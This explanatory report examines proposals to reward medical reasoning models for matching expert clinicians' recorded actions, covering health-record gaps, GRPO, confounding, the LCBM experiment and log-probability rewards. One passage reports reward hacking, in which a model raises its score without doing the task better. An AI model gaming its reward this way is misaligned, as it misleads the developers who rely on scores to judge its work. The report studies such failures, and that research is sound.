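# Rewarding medical reasoning models for acting like expert clinicians

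## Background on clinical records, policies and rewards

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers improve such a model by scoring what it writes and adjusting it so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. The score can come from an answer key for a mathematics problem, but there is usually no key for a sick patient. One suggestion is to give the model a high score when the steps it proposes match what expert clinicians did. This idea uses terms from hospital record-keeping, reinforcement learning and causal inference. This section introduces them through one invented patient, a 67-year-old woman who walks into an emergency department at 14:10 with fever and abdominal pain.

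### What the record holds and what it leaves out

An electronic health record is a hospital's running database on its patients. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) is a public example covering about 425,000 emergency stays at one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. In such a database, the woman's visit opens with a row of triage data: temperature 102.4°F, heart rate 112, blood pressure 104/62, pain 7 out of 10, complaint "abdominal pain, fever". A nurse also rates her urgency as 2 on a scale from 1 (highest) to 5. According to MIMIC's *The triage table*, level 2 covers high-risk situations and unstable vital signs.

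Time-stamped entries follow. At 14:35 the doctor orders a blood count, liver tests and blood cultures. The white-cell count comes back high at 15:20, and at 15:40 the doctor orders an ultrasound of the gallbladder. An automated cabinet dispenses an antibiotic at 16:05, and the patient moves to a ward at 20:15. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the wider hospital database, which adds discharge summaries, radiology reports and a record of any death within a year of discharge.

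Her diagnosis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), is there too. But trained coders choose the emergency department's diagnosis codes for billing after the patient has left, so the code is a poor guide to what the doctor believed at 15:40, when appendicitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis were still possible.

A good deal of what clinicians do and learn never reaches the database. The dispensing table in MIMIC-IV-ED omits the large volumes of fluid that staff use for resuscitation, and Johnson and colleagues warn that even major interventions, such as putting a breathing tube into the windpipe, lack clear documentation. Laboratories usually phone or post interim culture results to the treating team, but the hospital database keeps only the final interpretation, so a doctor may act on a finding that no later reader can see. No field records that the woman looked grey, or that her daughter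 mentioned she had been confused since breakfast. *Hidden information* is what the clinician knew at the bedside but the record does not contain.

Written notes fill some of these gaps but add new errors. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared the notes of nine emergency physicians in training with what observers saw during 180 patient encounters. The observers could confirm 38.5% of the body systems that the notes said the physicians had asked about, and 53.2% of those listed as examined, counting only examinations an onlooker could verify. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, the errors were concentrated in less relevant examinations: 3 of 55 documented abdominal or genital examinations lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Nine trainees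 from one residency programme are a small sample, but the abdominal findings in the note on the woman with the sore belly are probably genuine, while the throat findings probably are not.

Even a correct entry can be hard to interpret. Hospitals draw routine blood samples in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round, while a test at an odd hour often means someone was worried. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes evidence that the hour of a laboratory order predicts death, in some cases better than the test result does. An order therefore reflects both clinical concern and the hospital's schedule.

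### States, actions, policies and outcomes

A statistician treats the visit as a sequence of decisions. The *state* at any moment is everything known about the patient so far. At 15:40 it includes the triage data, the earlier orders and the high white-cell count. An *action* is what the clinician does next, such as ordering a scan, giving a drug or sending the patient home. The *outcome* is the final result that matters, such as whether the woman is alive thirty days later.

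A *behavioural policy* is the probability that a clinician takes each possible action, given the state. It is written π(a | s), for action a and state s. *Deep Causal Behavioral Policy Learning* (Knecht, Zink and colleagues, 2025) uses the fuller form π_t(A_t | I_0:t), where I_0:t is the whole observed history up to time t. If 55% of doctors facing the state at 15:40 order a CT scan, 30% order an ultrasound and 15% order no imaging yet, those three percentages are the policy for that state. The woman's chart, with its single ultrasound order, is one *demonstration*, a recorded case of what a clinician did, used as training material.

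Estimating this policy from data is difficult because the doctor acted on everything at the bedside, but the data contain only what was recorded. Two patients with identical records may have looked quite different to the doctor treating them.

Language models also have policies. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action as the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Because a model's actions are text and a clinician's are things done to a patient, any scheme for training a model's policy on a clinician's has to match written steps to clinical actions.

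### How a reasoning model is trained

Training commonly begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. Each example has a question, some reasoning and an answer, and developers adjust the model to make each successive token of the example more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, which usually comes next, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from a fixed rule or from a *reward model*, a second model that rates the first one's output.

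The imitation stage is optional when the base model is already strong. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a version trained without it. Reinforcement learning alone raised that version's accuracy on a school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the developers first trained the main model to imitate thousands of examples.

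Worked examples can matter more in medicine. In *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Wu and Sun (2025) trained a small model to carry out medical calculations from patient notes. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy from 9.74% to 41.26%, and adding a warm-up on about 2,000 worked examples raised the final accuracy to 51.96%. The difference was largest for converting a dose of one drug into the equivalent dose of another. The untrained model rarely got one of these conversions right even in twelve attempts, so reinforcement learning alone had few correct answers to reinforce and left accuracy at 7.5%. With the warm-up first, accuracy reached 80%.

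The algorithm in both of these projects was *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples several answers to the same prompt and judges each against the others:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The method raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. It also limits how much the training objective can gain from changing an answer's probability in any one update, and it penalises divergence from a reference copy of the model.

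Suppose the prompt is the woman's record at 15:40 and the model writes four answers of two steps each, a proposed investigation and then a diagnosis. A rule gives 1 point if the diagnosis is cholecystitis and 0 otherwise. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The right-hand columns of the table show what changes if a reviewer scores each step instead.

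| Answer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Score for diagnosis | Advantage of both steps | Scores for each step | Advantage of steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ultrasound, because of the liver tests and the site of the pain | Cholecystitis | 1 | +1 | 1, 1 | +2, +1 |
| B | No tests, because gallstones are common at her age | Cholecystitis | 1 | +1 | 0, 1 | 0, +1 |
| C | Ultrasound, for the same reasons as A | Appendicitis | 0 | −1 | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
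| D | No tests, because a stomach virus is going round | Stomach virus | 0 | −1 | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |

An *outcome reward* scores only the final answer or result. The name can mislead in medicine, where the "outcome" may be a written diagnosis rather than anything that happened to a patient. A and B receive the same reward, although B guessed. *VeriGate* (2026) describes two consequences: every step of an answer receives the same credit, and when all the answers in a group score the same, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

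A *process reward* scores each intermediate step separately. In *DeepSeekMath*, the algorithm standardises the step scores across the whole group, then credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. B's empty first step gets a credit of 0 because the positive score for the lucky diagnosis offsets the step's own negative score. Training therefore no longer rewards that step, and it no longer punishes C for a sensible scan.

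The difference can also affect how a trained model behaves. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a model on simulated cases in which it had to request findings before acting, with a small penalty for each request. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, the best possible policy gathered four findings and then started emergency treatment. The model trained on outcome reward alone made its decision after one. A model also rewarded for requests that reduced uncertainty gathered four and chose correctly. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, and their diagnostic test set held only two high-risk cases, so the result is evidence that this failure can happen but gives little indication of how often.

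### Why medicine has few automatic checkers

DeepSeek could score mathematics by comparing the final answer with a known one, and programs by running them against test cases. Proof-checking software verifies every line of a formal argument. Parts of medicine allow similar checks. *MedCalc-R1* (2026) rewards a model for using the right formula and reaching the right number, and Lin and colleagues extended their method to matching patients with clinical trials and predicting recorded diagnoses. But a recorded diagnosis, which for the woman with cholecystitis would be a billing code, is a weaker standard than a calculated number.

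Most clinical decisions have no such standard. Whether the doctor was right to order an ultrasound at 15:40 depends partly on what would have happened after a CT scan instead, which nobody observed. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), an essay on machine-checked proof, says that a computer can re-run an analysis of medical data but cannot settle whether a clinical judgement was wise.

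Clinicians can grade the steps by hand, but this is expensive. The benchmark in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), built with practising clinicians, contains 40 cases and 305 labelled pieces of reasoning, which is useful for testing a model but very little for training one. The graders also need to agree on what counts as a fault. *MedPRMBench* (2026) lists fourteen kinds of fault, including tests that don't change any decision. To spot that fault, a grader has to know what the decision would have been without the test.

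A learned reward model could do the grading at scale. DeepSeek's developers declined to use one for reasoning tasks because they had seen *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing the task any better.

### Causes and counterfactuals

Judging an action by what it does for the patient takes three more definitions, for which Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, provide a glossary. A *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened under an action that the clinician did not in fact take. The notation covers taken and untaken actions alike:

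Y_a = the patient's outcome if the clinician takes action a

The *causal effect* of an action is the difference it makes. If 1 stands for giving the antibiotic at once and 0 for waiting, the average effect across a group of patients is

E[Y_1 − Y_0]

where E means the average. The woman received the antibiotic, so her Y_0 will never be known, and the same holds for everyone who has ever received a treatment. Researchers can estimate effects for groups but cannot observe them in one person.

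A *confounder* is something that affects both the action and the outcome:

A ← C → Y

How ill the patient looks is a typical one. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients look gravely ill and 1,000 do not. An early antibiotic cuts the risk of death from 30% to 20% in the first group and from 3% to 2% in the second. Doctors give it to 800 of the gravely ill patients and 200 of the others. Of the 1,000 treated patients, 164 die, compared with 84 of the 1,000 untreated patients. The antibiotic therefore appears to nearly double the risk of death, even though it cuts that risk by a third in both groups.

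Comparing similar patients removes confounding, provided the record shows who looked ill. *Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) states the condition as Y_a ⊥ A | C, meaning that among patients with the same recorded characteristics C, the action taken is unrelated to how they would have fared under either choice. No one can verify this condition from observational data alone, and it may be false if clinicians saw that a patient looked ill but did not record it.

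### Three questions that sound alike

The policy π(a | s) describes how often clinicians choose each action for a patient like this, here 55% CT, 30% ultrasound and 15% no imaging. With enough records, a model can estimate these probabilities without evaluating whether CT is a good choice.

What good clinicians do is a narrower question, and answering it requires a way to identify them. A low death rate is not enough evidence on its own, because a doctor may see healthier patients. Knecht and colleagues define the best clinician for a type of patient as the one under whose care such patients would fare best. This is a counterfactual claim about the clinician's whole way of working, not about any single decision.

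Which action would help this patient is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing the expected outcome under each available action, E[Y_a | s]. An excellent doctor's policy need not reveal the answer. Suppose the best clinicians order ultrasound first in 70% of such cases. Their patients may do well because of the scan, or because these doctors start antibiotics an hour sooner, while the preference for ultrasound is just a custom of the hospital where they trained. Such a custom is a *non-causal practice pattern*, a regularity in what clinicians do that does not reflect what the action does for the patient.

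Knecht and colleagues conjectured that a reasoning model could earn its process reward by matching the behaviour of the best clinicians. The central question is whether such a model would learn their *clinical logic*, meaning the relations between findings, actions and expected effects that make an action right for a patient, or would also pick up behaviour that came from hidden information, habit or error. Part of this question is whether choosing the clinicians by their causal effect on outcomes would prevent the resulting harm.

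## The proposal to use the best clinicians' behaviour as a reward

Doctors often treat similar patients differently, and some get better results. Knecht and colleagues argue that most care falls in a grey area that neither guidelines nor clinical trials cover, so one way to improve it is to find the doctors who do best with a given type of patient and learn what they do.

Their method has three parts. Researchers first train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict what clinicians in general will do next. The authors call this a *large clinical behavioural model*, or LCBM. Researchers then train copies of it further on the cases of individual clinicians, which gives a separate policy for each one. Finally, they estimate which clinician would achieve the best outcomes for each type of patient, using a causal analysis that relies on near-random assignment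 of patients to doctors. If I stands for what the record shows when a doctor takes on the case, then

j*(I) = the clinician with the best expected outcome for patients with record I

π* = the behavioural policy of clinician j*(I)

The paper calls π* "optimal", but for any one type of patient it can be no better than the best doctor in the data.

Most of the paper describes the causal model, the estimation methods and an experiment with the LCBM. It also suggests practical uses, such as measuring the quality of care, coaching doctors and supporting their decisions. The idea of using the LCBM to train a reasoning model takes up one paragraph near the end.

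### The argument in five premises

In that paragraph the authors conjecture that the LCBM captures the clinical logic of high-quality clinicians, which language models trained on medical texts lack. They suggest using the optimal policy as a process reward. The argument needs five premises:

1. Clinicians' actions hold knowledge that medical text does not.
2. A sequence model can learn clinicians' policies from health records.
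3. Researchers can identify the clinicians whose care causes better outcomes.
4. Agreement with those clinicians' policy is a good reward for each step of a model's reasoning.
5. A model trained on that reward acquires the logic behind the actions.

The support for these premises is uneven. The paper draws on economics and philosophy to support premise 1 and reports an experiment for premise 2. It derives premise 3 mathematically from assumptions about how patients are assigned to doctors. Premises 4 and 5 are the conjecture itself, which the paper leaves to future work.

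There is also a gap between premises 3 and 4. The derivation shows that if doctors affect patients only through recorded actions, a model that copied the best doctor's whole policy would give patients the same expected outcome as that doctor. But a process reward scores single steps, and Knecht and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not show which actions make the best doctors better. They describe separate work in progress on that question.

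They also call the causal part of the method "crucial" to the reward because it would ensure that the logic comes from good clinicians. Without it, the reward would favour whatever clinicians usually do.

### Do actions hold knowledge that text does not?

The authors argue that a system that learns only from language can learn only "textbook" medicine, because nobody has written down at scale how experienced doctors reason. They cite two older ideas to support learning from actions instead.

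One idea behind the proposal is revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. A shopper who buys apples when pears were just as affordable has revealed a preference for apples. If the shopper's choices are consistent, an economist can work out how the shopper ranks goods without asking. The other idea is tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi described in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He argued that people know more than they can tell. Someone can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Polanyi's idea gives a reason to expect that expert doctors know things the textbooks leave out, and Samuelson's suggests a way to recover that knowledge from what they do.

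Revealed preference shows what a shopper wants, which may be the wrong thing. Similarly, an order for a CT scan shows that the doctor preferred a scan, given the doctor's beliefs, the time available and any worry about being sued, but not that the scan was the right choice. The inference also depends on knowing the alternatives. A doctor who orders CT because the ultrasound technician has gone home has not revealed a preference for CT over ultrasound.

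Polanyi's account raises a different problem. He thought that people learn a craft by working alongside a master. A medical apprentice sees the same patient as the master, but a model trained on records receives the master's orders without observing the patient.

Still, some orders clearly do reflect what clinicians know. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only administrative data generated by clinicians' decisions. The accompanying essay explains that, for example, doctors order certain tests because they already suspect a heart attack, so a model given those orders can predict the patient's outcome accurately. The essay adds that such a model doesn't help the doctors, because it tells them what they already suspected.

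This is good evidence for premise 1, since the order shows that the doctor noticed something. However, it records the doctor's suspicion but not the reasons for it. A reasoning model that learns to request heart-attack tests still has to work out which patients need them. If the doctor suspected a heart attack because the patient looked grey, the record may contain nothing for the model to learn from.

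Other behaviour carries little information about the patient. The routine early-morning blood draw is one example, and Knecht and Kolstad, who co-wrote the proposal, have helped to document a more troubling one. *Thinking versus Doing* (Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues, 2026) studied how mental workload changes emergency doctors' decisions, using near-random pairings of patients and doctors, detailed medical records and computer audit logs. The same doctor admitted 28% more patients of the same kind when the doctor's cognitive load was in its highest tenth than when it was in its lowest. A doctor who admits 25 of every 100 patients when load is lowest would admit 32 when it is highest.

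Handel and colleagues also found that doctors under high load thought less and took more diagnostic actions, which were less precise. A sequence model learns from every recorded order, so a hurried hour that produces more orders also produces more training data, of lower quality.

Choosing excellent doctors would not solve this problem, because the same doctor acts differently in quiet and busy hours. The model will learn a blend of both behaviours unless its input includes how busy the department was.

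*Doctor Decision-Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2026), a review of the economic research, lists beliefs, training, experience, peers, financial incentives and time constraints as influences on doctors' decisions. Training and experience are the kind of influence premise 1 needs. But if a hospital earns more from scans, that incentive will also affect what its doctors order, and a model that predicts orders will learn its effect just as readily.

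Premise 1 is therefore true in a weak form, since actions contain some knowledge that text lacks. The proposal needs the stronger claim that this knowledge explains enough of the pattern in doctors' orders for a model to gain more than it loses by copying them. Knecht and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which language models struggled to predict real clinical actions, but this is weak evidence for the stronger claim. To predict orders well, a model also has to know a department's customs, such as when it draws blood and which tests its order form bundles together. A model that knows plenty of medicine could still fail because it lacks those details.

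### Training a model on emergency visits

The experiment on premise 2 used records from the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The training set covered 180,000 visits by 115,000 patients, all with at least one of six common complaints: abdominal pain, fever, cough, vomiting, chest pain or shortness of breath.

Each visit became a sequence of actions, limited to the 900 or so most common procedures. These sequences provided about 1.67 million training pairs, each with everything done so far as the input and the next set of orders as the target. The targets are sets because doctors often order several things at once, three on average in these data. The model has 53 million parameters, which is very small compared with today's language models, and can take in up to 512 past actions.

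Those past actions are its only input. At 15:40 the model would know that the woman's doctor had ordered a blood count, liver tests and blood cultures. It would not know that she was 67 or had a fever, or that her white-cell count had come back high. If the count had been normal, the model would have made exactly the same prediction. It can therefore learn only

π(next action | past actions)

and not the policy π(a | s) that the proposal calls for, in which the state s includes test results and symptoms. The authors describe a way to attach a result to each action, such as a laboratory value to a blood test, but they did not use it here.

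They also give a theoretical reason to expect that a transformer can learn clinical policies. A 2020 theorem shows that transformers can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another, to any desired accuracy. A suitable network therefore exists, but the theorem does not guarantee that training on a finite set of records will find it, and they say they know of no statistical theory that does.

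### How well it predicted the next orders

Knecht and colleagues tested the model on 300,000 pairs that were not in its training data. For each pair, the model ranks every possible action by its predicted probability. *Mean top-k accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the average rank of the doctor's actual orders is k or better. Suppose the model ranks the woman's three 14:35 orders 1st, 4th and 19th. Their average rank is 8, so the prediction counts as a success for k = 10, even though one order was outside the top ten. If the ranks were 1, 2 and 40, the average would be about 14 and the prediction would fail for k = 10. A more lenient measure, *min top-k accuracy*, uses only the best-ranked of the actual orders.

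The table shows how both measures change with the number of actions already on record.

| Past actions | Mean top-5 | Mean top-10 | Min top-1 | Min top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 1.4% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% |
| 50–99 | 6.0% | 24.2% | 2.4% | 31.8% |
| 100–149 | 17.5% | 31.6% | 2.3% | 37.6% |
| 200–249 | 31.4% | 37.6% | 6.2% | 43.7% |
| 300–349 | 34.2% | 39.1% | 19.5% | 48.6% |
| 400 or more | 40.0% | 44.1% | 20.7% | 55.4% |

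The model has clearly learned something, since ten random guesses from about 900 actions would include any particular order only about 1% of the time. But the paper does not compare the model with a simple rule that always ranks the most common orders first, so it is hard to tell how much of the model's accuracy comes from using the details of each case.

The upper rows are also more typical than the lower ones. The average training input was 88.9 actions long, which falls in the band where mean top-10 accuracy is 24%. Only visits with very many recorded actions can contribute to the bottom row, so accuracy improves down the table partly because the mix of patients changes. The paper also suggests that later steps are easier to predict because the earlier ones have narrowed the possibilities.

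Their second measure, *quantile accuracy*, gives more flattering numbers:

quantile accuracy = 1 − (position of the actual order ÷ number of possible actions)

An order at the top of the ranking scores 100%, and one in the middle scores 50%. The mean was 83.22% and the median 89.23%. One of the paper's calculations uses 882 possible actions, and with that many, the median score puts the actual order at about 95th place. A list of 95 suggestions would not be much help to a doctor deciding what to do next.

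The breakdown of this measure contains an error. Every context-length group scores at least 86.8%, so the overall mean cannot be the reported 83.22%. The mistake is probably in the context-length figures, because the groups by learned separation, a measure of how well the model distinguishes when an action is coming, do average about 83%.

By the same measure, accuracy drops steeply after about the first five actions and recovers later. The authors hypothesize that the number of possible histories grows faster than the data at that stage. Another possibility is that the first few entries of an emergency visit are mostly routine, and prediction becomes hard once the doctor starts responding to the particular patient.

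*Learned separation* is defined for each action a:

Δ(a) = average predicted probability of a when it comes next − average predicted probability of a when it does not

If the model gives a gallbladder ultrasound an average probability of 4% just before doctors order one and 0.3% at other times, its separation is 3.7 percentage points. Across all actions, the average probability was ten times higher when the action came next than when it did not, but still low (0.5% against 0.05%). Separation was zero or negative for about a fifth of actions.

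Mean top-10 accuracy reached 99.26% for the actions with the highest separation. The authors propose using separation to restrict a model to actions it can predict reliably, which they expect to reduce invented or unfounded answers. Separation tends to be higher for actions that occur more often in the training data, but they found it a better guide to accuracy than frequency alone.

### What weak early predictions would mean for a reward

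A process reward would be most useful early in a visit, when many diagnoses are still possible and the choice of test matters most, but this is also when the LCBM predicts worst. When a patient has fewer than 50 actions on record, none of the doctor's actual orders are among the LCBM's top ten predictions in almost four cases out of five. In those cases, a reward based on the LCBM's ranking would give a low score to a reasoning model that proposed exactly what the doctor ordered.

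An accurate model of doctors' behaviour will sometimes assign low probabilities. When doctors are split between CT and ultrasound, for example, it should divide its probability between the two. The reward would then favour the more common choice, whether or not it suits the particular patient.

Low probabilities caused by missing information would do more harm. The reasoning model receives the woman's high white-cell count as input, but a reward model built on this LCBM would not. It would give more reward to whatever doctors usually do after ordering the same tests, based on all patients, including those whose results were normal. A reasoning model could therefore lose reward for responding sensibly to the abnormal result.

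The training algorithm, GRPO, could make matters worse because it scales scores by their spread within the group, which can turn tiny differences into large ones. If the LCBM gave four proposed steps probabilities of 0.006, 0.006, 0.004 and 0.004, and those were the scores, the advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1. These are the advantages that right and wrong diagnoses received in the gallbladder example, but here the differences might be only noise.

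Scoring only the actions with high learned separation would avoid many unreliable scores, but most of those actions would probably be common ones. The reward would then provide the least guidance on unusual decisions, where an expert's judgement may be most valuable.

A better LCBM may still be possible. Its developers kept the model deliberately simple and expect larger ones trained on more data to do much better. They report a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁸, thousands of times smaller than is usual for a transformer of this size. Unless this is a misprint, the model may have been far from fully trained. Adding vital signs, test results and notes would address its most obvious weakness.

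The LCBM in the paper represents the general behaviour of one emergency department. As a reward, it would encourage a reasoning model to act like a typical doctor there. Even a much more accurate version would not be the reward that the paper proposes. The LCBM was not fine-tuned on individual clinicians or used to train a reasoning model, and the paper does not estimate which UCSF doctors achieved better outcomes.

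### From the paper to a company

The paper states that a patent filing covers its contents. Three of its authors, Knecht, Kolstad and Petersen, have since taken the idea into business as co-founders of Knit Health, which grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley. In its launch announcement, Knit Health describes an LCBM trained on the records of more than 130 million patients across 30 American health systems. The training combines reinforcement learning, causal inference and behavioural cloning (direct imitation of recorded actions). Truveta (2026), which supplies the data, says they include clinical notes, imaging and deaths. The newer model can therefore draw on far more information than the 2025 version.

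In November 2026 the company announced $35 million in funding and a model called Med-BEAM, which predicts what care a patient will need next. *Knit Health raises $35m for Med-BEAM, a world model for healthcare* (Dina, 2026) reports Knit Health's claim that, in its own comparison with models from frontier AI labs, Med-BEAM was up to four times more accurate at predicting clinical actions, and 250 times cheaper. That result would support premise 2 more strongly than the original experiment did, though we can't tell from a ratio how often Med-BEAM is right. It supports premise 1 less strongly, because some of the advantage could come from knowing hospital routines. Med-BEAM also checks its predictions against real clinical outcomes and can flag cases where the evidence is too thin.

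The company's immediate aim is to sell the model. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Knit Health CEO on the AI startup building healthcare’s connective tissue* that the new funding will speed up sales and that Kolstad says many hospitals are interested. In June 2026, Kolstad received a health-economics award for the abstract of the original work (Compass Lexecon, *Jonathan Kolstad Receives 2026 ASHEcon Program Chair Award*, 2026).

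The authors do not appear to have published a test of the reward conjecture. The closest public hint is an undated Knit Health job advertisement, *Chief of Staff*, which says the company's architecture "learns to reason like physicians" and that the company is using its model together with clinical language models. It does not explain how the two are combined, and they could work side by side without either training the other.

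According to the launch announcement, Knit Health also fine-tunes its model to each health system's practice patterns, capacity limits and referral habits. This makes sense for directing referrals and managing patient flow, where predictions have to fit the local hospital to be useful. A reward for clinical reasoning would instead need fine-tuning towards the doctors whose patients do best, even where they depart from local custom.

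## How demonstrations and policies are turned into a reward

Suppose a developer had an accurate model of the best clinicians' policy. Training would still need a rule that turns the policy's probabilities into scores, and Knecht and colleagues do not give one. The natural choice is the logarithm of the probability that the expert policy assigns to the proposed action:

r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s)

Here π_E is the policy of whichever clinicians the developer chose as experts. Probabilities multiply along a series of decisions, so their logarithms add. The total reward for a visit is the log-probability that the experts would have made that series of decisions.

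A second invented patient is a 50-year-old man with pain in his side that may be a kidney stone. Given his record, 60% of the experts order a CT scan, 30% order an ultrasound and 10% order no imaging. These actions earn rewards of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. The reward has no lower limit. An action with a probability of one in ten thousand scores −9.2 and one with a probability of one in a million scores −13.8, so small errors in estimating the probabilities of rare actions can produce large differences in reward.

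### What a strong reward does to a split vote

If training did nothing except maximise this reward, the model would order CT for every such patient, because no other action scores as high. With the penalty that GRPO applies for diverging from a reference model, the objective becomes

maximise E_π[log π_E(a | s)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π_ref(a)), which is zero when the model matches the reference and grows as the two diverge. β sets the weight of this term, so a smaller β gives the reward more influence.

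A tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, gives the solution for any reward r. It follows from writing the objective as a single sum:

Σ π(a) [r(a) − β log(π(a) / π_ref(a))] = −β Σ π(a) log( π(a) / (π_ref(a) · e^(r(a)/β)) )

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is −β times the divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β). A divergence is never negative, so the objective peaks when the two are identical. With r = log π_E, the exponential simplifies and the optimum is

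π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · π_E(a | s)^(1/β)

The table applies this to the man with the painful side, using a reference model that starts with no preference among the three actions.

| β | CT | Ultrasound | No imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

At β = 1, the model chooses each option as often as the experts do. At β = 0.1, it orders CT for 999 of 1,000 patients, although four in ten experts would have done something else. Developers generally set β well below 1 in this kind of training, so a strong reward would make the model choose the majority's option for almost every patient.

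A real reference model would already give some options higher probability than others. If it had learned the 60/30/10 split from medical text, even β = 1 would give 78/20/2, because the formula multiplies the two sets of probabilities and so counts the same split twice.

GRPO reinforces this tendency. Suppose it samples four answers for this patient, and two propose CT, one ultrasound and one no imaging. Their advantages are +0.85, +0.85, −0.10 and −1.60. Training makes ultrasound slightly less likely, though 30% of the experts would have chosen it.

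Whether this matters depends on why the experts disagreed. If the minority made mistakes, training would remove those mistakes and the model would be more reliable than a typical expert. But the patients who had an ultrasound may have differed in a way the record doesn't show, in which case training would remove correct exceptions.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a mathematical analysis of how policies depend on rewards, shows that when two actions are nearly tied, a small change in the reward can abruptly switch which one is best, even though the value of each action changes smoothly. Suppose one year's records show 45% of experts choosing CT and 44% choosing ultrasound, and the next year's show the reverse. With β = 0.01, a model trained on the first year would order CT for about 90% of these patients, and a model trained on the second would order ultrasound for about 90%. Xu proves that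 rewarding a policy for staying varied removes such jumps but makes its behaviour more random.

### When frequency measures value

The log-probability reward helps patients only if experts choose better actions more often. Economists have a standard model of choice in which this is true. Let Q(s, a) be the value the expert sees in taking action a now and carrying on as usual afterwards. The expert perceives each Q with some random error and picks the action that looks best. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the choice probabilities are

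π_E(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

where α is the size of the errors. Zeng and colleagues trace such models to early work on how people tell similar stimuli apart and how commuters choose their transport. Taking logarithms gives

log π_E(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α, with V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

The difference Q − V is the action's advantage, which is how the action's value compares with the overall value of the state. (GRPO's advantage is a different quantity.) Under this model, an action's log-probability is its advantage divided by α. The man's 60/30/10 split would mean that experts value CT 0.69α more than ultrasound and 1.79α more than no imaging.

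Substituting this into the earlier optimum gives π ∝ π_ref · exp(Q / αβ). With a neutral reference, the trained model chooses like an expert whose errors have shrunk from α to αβ, which makes them ten times smaller at β = 0.1. This is the best theoretical argument for premise 4, the claim that agreement with experts is a good reward, because the sharpening that looked like a fault would actually remove noise.

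The argument depends on the choice model, which is doubtful here for several reasons. As with revealed preference, Q reflects whatever the experts wanted, which may not be the patient's health. The error size α also varies from one decision to another, so the reward does not distinguish firm customs from important choices. Nearly every patient in an emergency department has a temperature reading because the protocol requires one, so that action gets an excellent score whether or not it matters for the patient. A hard decision about surgery may divide experts evenly even though a great deal depends on it.

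The probabilities also depend on how the hospital names its orders. Suppose its system has one code for CT with contrast dye and another for CT without, and experts use each for 30% of patients like this man. Ultrasound, at 30%, then earns the same reward as either kind of CT, even though experts still order CT twice as often.

Records of clinicians' choices cannot show whether the model is correct, because the model can fit any set of choice probabilities. For example, setting Q to α log π_E gives exactly 60/30/10. Testing the model requires separate evidence of what happened to the patients.

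### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring from an agent's behaviour the reward it appears to pursue. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem for machine learning in 2000. One difficulty is that a reward of zero for every action fits any expert's behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. A choice model such as the one above rules this answer out, since under that model an expert with nothing to gain would choose at random, and real experts do not.

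Even so, the reward remains quite ambiguous. Zeng and colleagues note that, in general, several reward functions can fit a set of observed preferences equally well, unless the reward for some reference action is already known. Adding five points to the reward for every action available in the man's case would leave the experts' choices unchanged. Their choices determine only the differences in reward between actions, in units of α. The experts may prefer CT because it saves lives or because it saves ten minutes, and their choices don't show which.

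*Reward shaping* produces many more alternatives. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), with zero for the end of the visit, and change the reward for each step to

r′ = r + Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over a whole visit the added terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(first state), which no decision can change, so the same policy is best under both rewards. The rewards for individual steps can still be quite different. For example, one version might give three points for taking a blood culture, while another gives nothing for the culture and three points for acting on its result.

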